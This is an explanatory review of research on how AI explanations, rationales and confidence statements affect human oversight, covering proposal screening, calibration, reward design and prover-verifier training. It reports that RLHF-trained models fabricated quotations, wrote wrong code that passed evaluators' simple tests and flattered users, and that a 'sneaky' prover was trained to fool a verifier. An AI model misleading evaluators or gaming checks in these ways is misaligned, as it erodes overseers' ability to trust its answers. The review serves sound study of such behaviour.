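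The researchers drew 48 proposals at random from the 531 submitted to a competition on fairer access to health care. GPT-4 judged each proposal on each criterion, wrote a rationale of about 200 words and gave a probability that the proposal met the criterion. The researchers counted any probability below 75% as a fail, which left 20 proposals with a recommendation to pass. The AI was strict partly because they chose this threshold, which they call somewhat arbitrary, to suit MIT Solve's wish to reject more than half of its applications.

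Of the 228 screeners, 72 were experts (MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 were business undergraduates and members of a leadership programme for students and recent graduates from low-income backgrounds. Each person worked under two of the three conditions, with a two-and-a-half-minute countdown for each proposal. Together they made 3,002 decisions. Everyone could read the full application and open an AI-written summary of it, so even people working without AI advice had some help from AI.

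### Where the rationale made a difference

The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's recommendation. Screeners in the first column never saw the recommendation, so their figures show how often people reached the same decision as the AI on their own.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI advice | Recommendation alone | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
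| Fail on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All recommendations | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The recommendation alone raised overall agreement with the AI by 19 points. Adding a written rationale raised it by only two more, a difference that chance could easily produce. The rationale had a clear effect only when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on subjective grounds, where it raised agreement by a further 12 points.

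If we assume the AI only ever moved screeners towards its own view, we can also use these figures to estimate how many changed their minds. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on subjective grounds, about 27% of the screeners who would otherwise have passed it switched after seeing only the recommendation, and 42% switched after also seeing the rationale. For objective rejections, the shares were 56% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without a rationale, screeners gave GPT-4's opinions much less weight than its factual claims, and adding the rationale closed about half of that gap.

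This fits the idea that people check an answer when checking is easy. A screener can quickly look for a prototype in the application, but can't settle from it whether a project is worth a reviewer's time. However, the two kinds of rejection also involved different proposals. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 rejected only about 17 of the 48 on subjective grounds, so the main finding about rationales depends on few cases.

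The experts moved towards the AI's rejections about as much as the students did, whether or not the AI gave a rationale. DHInsights reports a more encouraging result in medicine, where trained clinicians resisted a language model's explanations when these conflicted with their own judgement. The explanations still did not make the clinicians' diagnoses significantly more accurate than the AI's prediction alone.

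### Whether screeners stopped looking

Lane and colleagues recorded mouse clicks for everyone except the MIT Solve staff. Among screeners who saw only a recommendation to reject on subjective grounds, those who clicked more were more likely to reject the proposal. The researchers found no such link among screeners who also saw a rationale. They suggest that screeners without a rationale searched the application for the reason behind the recommendation, while those with one felt less need to.

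The evidence for this is indirect. Screeners chose how much to click, and total clicks differed only slightly across the three conditions. Decision times did not differ, though the countdown left little room for them to vary.

In the eye-tracking study *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations of an AI's advice drew people's gaze away from the shift plan they were deciding about. The explanations did not significantly change how much advice people accepted or how confident they were. Explanations may therefore lead people to look less at the evidence without changing their decisions, at least when the advice is sound or they would have taken it anyway.

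### From an advantage to a paradox

In their 2024 paper, Lane and colleagues already warned that screeners might accept persuasive rationales uncritically. But their main results were about how far people followed the AI, which is easy to mistake for success. *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary of the paper by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, called the version of the AI with rationales "particularly effective" because screeners were more likely to follow it.

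The paper also included a supplementary analysis that used outside judges' ratings to assess whether people had chosen good proposals. Screeners who saw recommendations without rationales chose better proposals than both other groups. This comparison became central when the researchers reissued the study as *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025). *Narrative AI* reinterpreted the same experiment by judging the decisions against in-depth expert evaluations of the proposals. The paradox is that organisations add explanations to help people oversee an AI, but the explanations made people follow it more without improving their choices. Lane and colleagues also reported that screeners followed the AI more when its rationales were persuasive and consistent across the criteria, and suggested that people use coherence as a shortcut for judging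 quality.

The abstract of the 2025 paper makes the effect of explanations look larger than it was. It gives a figure of 19 percentage points right after the claim that explanations increase reliance, but that figure is the effect of AI assistance in general, and the recommendation without an explanation accounts for nearly all of it.

The newest version is more critical still. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers as finding that bare recommendations improved decisions and that rationales did not. They argue that rationales made people less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong, by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". (Wright describes all 228 participants as experienced evaluators, although most were students or recent graduates.)

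In all three versions, rationales brought no improvement over recommendations alone. In the 2025 version, people with rationales still did better than people without any AI advice, but in the newest version the rationale cancelled the benefit of the recommendation. That difference matters to an organisation deciding whether to use such a tool, and it suggests that the result depends on how the researchers measured quality.

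### How many good proposals were lost

According to Wright, the rationales "substantially" increased false negatives, which are proposals that screeners rejected but the expert panel would have advanced. Wright does not report how often people followed wrong recommendations, but the 2024 figures limit how large the increase in false negatives could be. Screeners passed 68% of proposals without AI advice, 62% with a bare recommendation and 57% with a rationale as well. Adding the rationale therefore led to about five more rejections per 100 decisions than the bare recommendation did.

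Some of those rejections were correct by the panel's standard. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the technology company Okoone, reports that rationales also reduced the number of weak proposals that screeners let through. The increase in wrongful rejections must therefore be smaller than five per 100 decisions. It could still be large in relative terms. If screeners who saw a recommendation without a rationale wrongly rejected 10 proposals per 100 decisions, a rise to 14 would be an increase of 40%.

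### What counts as a wrong rejection

A "wrong" recommendation here is one that disagrees with a panel of four experts, according to Okoone's count. Another four experts might have chosen differently. Lane and colleagues accept in their 2024 paper that creative work of this kind has no correct answer to compare with, and that an idea's quality can be hard to judge even after someone has put it into practice. Their use of in-depth evaluations partly addresses this problem, since the screeners had only two and a half minutes.

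Random errors by the panel would not explain the result. Suppose the panel misjudges one proposal in five, independently of what the screeners decided. A true difference of 10 points in accuracy between two groups would then appear as 6 points. Such errors make real differences look smaller, but on average they do not create a difference or reverse one.

A panel that was too lenient or too strict would be a bigger problem, because the rationales mainly made people reject more, and whether that counts as harm depends on how strict the panel was. MIT Solve wanted to reject more than half of its applications, and even the screeners with rationales rejected only 43%. A panel that applied MIT Solve's target would probably have counted more of the extra rejections as correct.

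The right number of rejections also depends on the consequences of each mistake. Letting a weak proposal through takes up some of a reviewer's time, while rejecting a strong one may end its chances in the competition. Okoone reports that the researchers think rationales could be useful in fraud detection and quality control, where an organisation may prefer people to err on the side of caution.

The number of proposals also limits the conclusion. The experiment includes 3,002 decisions, but GPT-4 recommended rejecting only 28 proposals. If the panel would have advanced a quarter of those, all the study's evidence about following wrong rejections would come from seven proposals.

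### Persuasion with a known answer

Marusich and colleagues avoided the benchmark problem in their experiment on predicting incomes and course results by using cases with recorded outcomes. For each task, one group saw only GPT-4o's prediction. The other three groups also saw an explanation, which was either neutral, in a persuasive style, or written at the researchers' request in a style of "propaganda and logical fallacies". Each of the eight groups had 40 people, who judged 20 cases each and learned after every case whether they had been right.

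In one case, the model predicted that a 28-year-old manager earned more than $108,000 a year, although she worked only 28 hours a week. The neutral explanation mentioned the short hours but added that executives often receive bonuses and stock options. The persuasive one presented the short hours as a possible sign of a high hourly wage. The propagandistic one called them a strategic choice and compared her degree to a sword. All three explained away the most obvious evidence against the prediction, and a reader could not have checked any of these interpretations from the table.

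Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would follow the AI more and become less accurate as the text became more persuasive, but neither prediction held. People followed the AI significantly more often when its prediction came with the neutral explanation, a plain list of reasons, than when it came alone (p = .03). The increase with the persuasive explanation was not significant (p = .09), and the propagandistic text had less effect, perhaps because readers found it unconvincing.

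Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats (p = .44), and neither did the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. An unplanned exploratory analysis suggests why following a fairly accurate AI more often did not help. People followed its right predictions more than its wrong ones in every format, but the explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

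That pattern alone would not keep accuracy the same, because GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time. If an explanation made people follow both right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, their accuracy would rise by 2 points, because they would gain on 70% of cases and lose on 30%. For accuracy to stay the same, reliance on wrong predictions would have to rise more than twice as much as reliance on right ones. With 80 people per format, the experiment could easily miss a 2-point gain, so it does not rule out a small benefit.

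The evidence that more persuasive text did additional harm is also exploratory. People took longest to decide after reading the propagandistic explanations, even though timing began only once the full text had appeared. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw its prediction alone, and 31% when they saw the neutral explanation, compared with 23% for the persuasive text and 24% for the propagandistic text. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between the first two formats combined and the last two combined about one time in eight.

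## Telling users how confident the model is

A written rationale supports the recommended answer whether the model had strong grounds for it or was close to guessing. An assistant could also tell users how likely its answer is to be right. Language models can estimate this fairly well, but the text users see normally leaves the estimate out. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the models' estimates with how likely people thought the answers were to be right, judging from the text alone.

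### What people infer from an explanation

The researchers gave multiple-choice exam questions to GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and trivia questions to GPT-4o mini (which the paper mostly calls GPT-4o). They recorded the probability each model assigned to its answer, then had the model explain the answer. The study's 301 participants each read 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, but not its probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Of these participants, 122 read the models' default explanations and 179 read altered versions.

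Steyvers and colleagues judged both sets of estimates by two measures. Calibration error is the average distance between confidence and accuracy, so zero is perfect. The AUC (area under the curve) measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The calibration gap and the discrimination gap are the differences between people and the model on these measures.

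| | Model's own estimate | People, default explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| AUC, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| AUC, GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

People who read the default explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own confidence estimates were much better at this. The calibration gap was large for multiple-choice questions but only 0.024 for trivia, so the paper's claim that the models' calibration error was much lower throughout does not hold for GPT-4o mini.

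The choice of questions may also explain some of people's overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions, but on only 63% of the questions people saw. Someone who expected the model's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions does not explain the discrimination gap, because raising every estimate by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged.

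Each altered explanation began with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". It was long (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words), or a bare statement of about nine words. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with bare statements, and most confident in those with long ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, so the extra text made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Both figures are lower than those for the default explanations, probably because the researchers assigned the openings without regard to the model's confidence, and "sure" often appeared with a wrong answer.

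The alterations changed both the content and the tone of the explanations. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. Its short "sure" explanation wrongly stated that collisions conserve velocity (they conserve momentum). The short "not sure" version ended with a different answer. People may therefore have responded to the reasons for doubt as well as to the words "not sure".

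The researchers estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two already matched. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" for confidence up to 65% and "sure" above 75%. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, and on trivia people's calibration error fell below the model's. But nobody used a system that worked this way, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, still better than 0.589.

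In the multiple-choice experiments, people also gave their own answers, and matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make these more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't much help someone who has no better way to find the right one. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

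### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes in small units of text called tokens, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities of the letters A to D and scaled them to add up to one. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

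Outsiders can't always get these token probabilities. The cloud service that Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) used to query five models for *Wrong with Confidence* returned none. The probabilities can also mislead when a model reasons before it answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that the token probabilities of a reasoning model's final answer were much too high, because the model had usually settled on the answer earlier in its trace. On one set of questions, they still separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other six methods compared, with an AUC of 0.72.

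Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. If seven out of ten agree, the confidence is 70%. Some methods first group answers that mean the same thing. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUC of 0.79 for a method of this kind, across 30 combinations of model and task. Generating several answers takes more computing time, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will still get a high confidence score.

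The simplest approach is to ask the model how confident it is. This works with any chat assistant, but the reply is also generated text and may be no more faithful than an explanation. Damani and colleagues cite several studies in which models overstated their confidence. They also cite one in which models trained on human feedback gave confidence figures that were better calibrated than their token probabilities, so neither source is always better.

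Researchers compute calibration error by sorting answers into bins by confidence, regardless of where the confidence scores come from. Then they compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The table shows 100 answers from an invented model.

| Average confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 10 points |
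| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

Weighting each distance by the bin's share of the answers gives 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.5 × 15 = 14 points, or a calibration error of 0.14. Overall, the model's average confidence is 81% and its accuracy is 71%. This difference is only 10 points because underconfidence in the lowest bin partly cancels overconfidence in the others, whereas calibration error adds the two together.

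A well-calibrated model can still discriminate poorly between its right and wrong answers, leaving the developer with a hard choice about which answers to show. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* gives the example of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its errors to 5% by withholding the answers it is least sure of, the developer would also have to withhold more than half of its right answers.

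### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and any confidence the model states has no effect on the reward. Damani and colleagues had a model state its confidence *q*, from 0 to 1, after each answer, and used the reward

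*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts.

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has a true chance *p* of being right, the average reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

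The average score is highest when the model's stated confidence, *q*, equals its chance of being right, *p*. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an average score of 0.36, while stating 1 gives 0.20. The highest average is *p*², so the model also scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

That second incentive depends on including *c* in the reward. With the squared term alone, a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and get the maximum reward of 0. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with an honest confidence of 0.6, would earn −0.24 on average. Another common way to score confidence, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, would create the same problem even with *c* included. The honest answer would then earn about −0.07 on average, while the deliberate error would still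 earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

| | Ordinary reward | Reward with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
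| Accuracy, six other tests | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The ordinary model's calibration error matches its error rate in both settings, 37% and 46%, as one would expect from a model that states nearly 100% confidence every time. The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. Prompting the ordinary model to reflect on its uncertainty reduced the error only from 37% to 34%.

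On unfamiliar tests, the new model's confidence was still off by 21 points on average, and it could be highly confident in two contradictory answers to the same question. In a separate experiment on mathematics, a second model trained to judge the first one's answers was as well calibrated (0.10) and had a higher AUC, 0.78 against 0.67. The method works, but a separate checker may do better on some tasks. Results from such a small model also may not hold for the much larger ones behind chat assistants.

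### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary tests encourage models to guess instead of expressing uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing always scores better on average, since even a 10% chance of being right is worth a tenth of a point. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still have scored "I don't know" below an answer with made-up facts.

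"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and not answering scores 0. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* > *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which contradicts its own formula). A model that is 70% sure would then lose 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2. Marcoccia and colleagues paid people to answer film questions under the same rule. A mistake cost as much as a right answer earned, so the threshold was 50%.

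The argument shows that the tests reward guessing, but not how much this affects the assistants people use. A developer could tell a model to guess during tests and to express doubt elsewhere. The same group published a version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

Human preferences may push models in the same direction. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested a reward model, a program trained on human ratings to score a chat assistant's answers. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with words such as "I'm certain" 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. The human ratings were only slightly biased against hedges, which appeared in 5.0% of the texts raters rejected and 4.5% of those they preferred.

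Recent models' hedges are a weak guide to their errors. In May 2026, Sadi and colleagues asked five models with public weights, including Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, for an AUC of 0.56. If a reader rejected every hedged answer and accepted the rest, 40% of the accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 44% if the reader accepted everything.

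When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. The error rate among their answers rose from 39% to 52%, but they hedged wrong answers about as often as before (27% against 22%, a difference that could be due to chance). For example, "Of which tribe was this chief?" has no single answer unless it's clear which chief the user means, so a reply without a hedge doesn't show the user that the model guessed which one.

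These results may understate what the models can do. The researchers used the lowest available reasoning settings and told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. The study measured only wording, so it does not show how well calibrated the models would be if asked for a percentage. It also does not show how the strongest commercial models would compare.

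### How people read words and numbers

When an assistant doesn't say how confident it is, it sounds certain to readers. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities along with only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". People could rely on the answer or choose to look it up later. They relied on it about 90% of the time after an expression of certainty, nearly 90% of the time after a plain opening such as "The answer is", and about 10% of the time after an expression of doubt.

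Another 25 people played 50 rounds of a game in which they saw complete answers and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up earned nothing. The AI always expressed certainty when it was right and doubt when it was wrong, and people made the right choice 97% of the time. These conditions were close to ideal, because the wording separated right and wrong answers perfectly and looking something up took no effort. The result still shows that people can learn to use such wording quickly.

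Stating the model's confidence as a number can also help. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve logic puzzles with advice from an AI that stated its confidence. The advice raised accuracy by 20 points when the confidence was well calibrated and by only 2 points when it was not. People tended to accept confident advice even when it was wrong, and miscalibrated, low-confidence advice led them to reject right answers.

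Part of this difference may be due to discrimination, which is how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If a system overstates its confidence by 10 points every time, its right answers still score higher than its wrong ones, and users can learn to adjust. A system that is confident when wrong and doubtful when right gives users no consistent error to correct for. The mistakes that Fregosi and colleagues describe look more like the second case.

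Even a calibrated number may have little effect if people don't know what to make of it. For *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked 50 people without medical training to judge whether skin lesions in 15 pictures were cancerous. People gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right about 12 of the 15. One group saw no confidence figure, and the others saw the AI's raw percentage, a calibrated percentage or a frequency. For example, when the AI called a picture benign with 72% confidence, the frequency group read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar pictures benign and be right about 51 of those.

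When people disagreed with the AI, only those who saw its confidence expressed as a frequency were clearly more likely to switch to its answer as that confidence rose. When the AI agreed with a person's wrong answer, the person's own confidence rose by an average of 13 points if they saw no confidence figure, but fell by an average of 2.5 points if they saw a frequency.

The wording of the frequencies is odd, however. If the AI calls a picture benign with 72% confidence, it would also call every other picture with that score benign, and about 72 in 100 of them would be benign. Cao and colleagues squared the confidence to get the 51, which makes differences look larger. Confidence levels of 60% and 95%, for example, become counts of 36 and 90. People may have responded to this wider spread rather than to the frequency format itself.

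None of the confidence formats made people less likely to switch to a wrong answer. People switched in 8 of 18 cases without a confidence figure, 12 of 24 with the raw percentage, 14 of 23 with the calibrated percentage and 12 of 21 with frequencies. These numbers are too small to rank the formats, and they come from only three pictures. One showed a cancer that the AI called benign with 94% raw confidence, although 86% of participants had first judged it correctly. Calibration describes a model's average record, so even a well-calibrated model will sometimes give a wrong answer with high confidence.

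### Better trust without better decisions

In a 2020 study by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, showing an AI's confidence as a frequency helped people calibrate their trust in it but did not make their decisions more accurate, according to Cao and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues showed probabilities with picture puzzles, which did not significantly improve accuracy either.

Suppose an AI is right on 90% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones, and a person working alone is right on 80% and 50%. Even if the person knows which cases the AI finds hard, they do best to follow it every time. Knowing the AI's confidence can improve their decisions only if they do better than the AI on some of the cases where it is unsure, or if they can look the answer up, ask someone else or put off the decision. Most experiments rule out these options, so they may understate how useful confidence information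 would be in ordinary life. Zhou and colleagues did let people look up answers, and those people used the AI's statements of confidence very well.

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) poses a stronger challenge. It found that overstating confidence can improve decisions. Participants answered two-choice questions about paintings, city photographs, sarcastic comments and incomes, then saw advice and could revise their answers. The advice appeared to come from an AI but was the average of earlier participants' answers. In a first round, the advice was right about 80% of the time, but people's accuracy after seeing it was only 74% to 77%, because they often kept their own answers.

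The researchers used these results to model how people respond to advice, then searched for the confidence levels that would lead to the most accurate decisions. The resulting rule raised the confidence shown but never changed the recommended answer. Such a rule could, for example, turn 60% into 80% and 90% into 96%.

The rule raised new participants' final accuracy on nearly all of the tasks. Participants in Britain did two of the tasks, and their accuracy was 5.2 points higher with overstated confidence than with the original figures. The gain was 8.5 points on the paintings task and 1.7 on the cities task.

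The explanation is probably that people gain from following better advice more often, which is how Bansal and colleagues explained earlier successes with AI explanations. When a person and the advice disagree on a two-choice question, exactly one is right. If overstated confidence makes people switch in ten more disagreements and the advice is right in seven of them, they gain seven right answers and lose three. If it is right in only three, they end up with four fewer right answers. The gains were indeed larger on tasks where the advice was right about 90% of the time than on those where it was right 78% of the time.

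Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use. It may also stop working once people notice that the figures are too high. The study did not test this, because participants never learned whether the advice on a particular question was right. Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when people do learn this, in two more versions of their game with 25 people each. In one, the AI expressed certainty about five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. People made the right choice 76% of the time in those rounds and 86% of the time in the last 30, although the wording was perfectly reliable by then. In the other version, the AI expressed doubt about five right answers, and people made the right choice 66% of the time in the first 20 rounds and 98% of the time in the last 30.

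## Training for approval and training for checkability

The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested scored plain statements far above hedged ones, so training an assistant to raise that score would teach it to sound sure. Such training might also make wrong answers harder to catch. Researchers reported in 2024 that it did, but a later re-examination found serious faults in their experiment's set-up. In another 2024 experiment, researchers trained a model to write solutions that a much weaker model could check.

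### From ratings to rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. People first rate a model's answers, or pick the better of two. Developers then train a reward model to predict those judgments, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. Finally, the assistant generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

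*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between an answer's correctness, a hurried person's opinion of it, and the reward model's prediction of that opinion. Training rewards the assistant based only on the prediction. If raters tend to miss certain errors, the reward model will give high scores to answers that contain them, and the assistant may learn to make more of them. The researchers wanted to know whether this happens when nobody is trying to build a misleading model.

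Their first task was reading comprehension. Each question was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and came with the right answer and a tempting wrong one. A small model, Llama 2 7B, had to choose an answer and argue for it. The researchers trained it with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models.

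The second task was programming. A program counted as right if it passed all of a problem's unit tests, which run it on fixed inputs and compare the output with the correct one. Each problem had 34 tests on average. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. People in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way, writing two or three simple tests of their own.

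### More approval, no more accuracy

Wen and colleagues hired two groups to judge the model's output from before and after training, and neither group knew which was which. 35 experienced readers judged answers to 250 questions, with three minutes per question and access to the passage. 10 students with programming experience judged solutions to 250 programming problems, and they had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

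| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's accuracy barely changed. The last row covers only the cases that the model got wrong both before and after training. If we assume that the model answered half of the questions correctly throughout, we can roughly estimate the change in discrimination from these figures. Training with the task-specific reward led people to approve about 22 more of every 100 wrong answers and about 10 fewer of every 100 right ones, so discrimination fell by about 31 points. With the general reward, it fell by about 15.

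The evaluators used the full three minutes per question both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they had not become lazier. Before RLHF, the model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended up supporting the other. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, which removed one of the few warning signs that had put readers off Theta's answers. The model also invented more convincing evidence. In an argument about open-access journals, it made up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

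The programming result is more troubling for anyone who relies on grounded checks, because these evaluators could run the code. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The model's earlier attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of those but failed the evaluator's first test. The reward had favoured programs that pass simple tests, which were the kind people used. Running a program is weak evidence that it is correct if the model has trained against the same kind of check.

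For comparison, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correctness itself. Its accuracy improved, and people's approval of wrong answers rose much less. On the reading questions, its arguments were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure, presumably because the reward did not depend on its arguments.

### What the model could not read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). During training, the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The code also left the passage out of the reward model's input, so the reward model could not check answers against it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training,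 the model chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model (Llama 3.1) that reasoned before answering, and full passages for both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original training, it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from having the full passages.

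The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters cannot read long sources either. That is true of many raters, but the evaluators in the experiment did have the passage, and a developer would have little reason to train an assistant on questions about text it cannot see. Chandna and colleagues also write that the original paper never mentions these limits. However, an easily overlooked table in its appendix lists the training inputs, and the passage is not among them.

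The re-examination also has gaps. It covers only one of the three settings and used no human evaluators, so it cannot show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. Still, even if people approved all 28 wrong answers in every 100, they would approve fewer than the roughly 35 implied by the original figures. The programming experiment had milder faults. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model.

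They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers and that this has happened in deployed systems. They attribute those cases to feedback from users, not paid raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o so flattering that it endorsed a user's claim to be God. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also made empty rhetoric and unverified claims more common. The results on rhetoric and unverified claims measure the wording of responses, not how many readers believed them.

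### Two provers and a verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a reward that would make solutions easier to check. They used school maths problems with known answers and two models from the GPT-4 family. The larger model, the prover, wrote solutions. The smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be right. Training the verifier took about a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover.

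Training went in rounds. The verifier first learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers then trained the prover in two roles, assigned through its instructions. In the helpful role it was rewarded for right solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it. Before the next round, the researchers added solutions from both roles to the training examples and trained a new verifier on them, which made it less likely to be fooled by the same tricks.

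The most effective reward compared each solution with others to the same problem. If the verifier's score was above the group's average, the prover gained the difference when the solution suited its role and lost the difference when it did not. Any other solution cost it one point. Here is how the rule would apply to four invented solutions with an average score of 1.0:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Helpful role earns | Sneaky role earns |
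|---|---|---|---|
| Right and clear | 2.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong, with a subtle flaw | 1.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Right but confusing | 0.4 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, with an obvious flaw | 0.4 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct but confusing solution is penalised more heavily than a subtly wrong one. A rule that put correctness first worked less well, though it seems more sensible. Under that rule, the two roles developed recognisably different styles, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to tell the styles apart without checking the reasoning.

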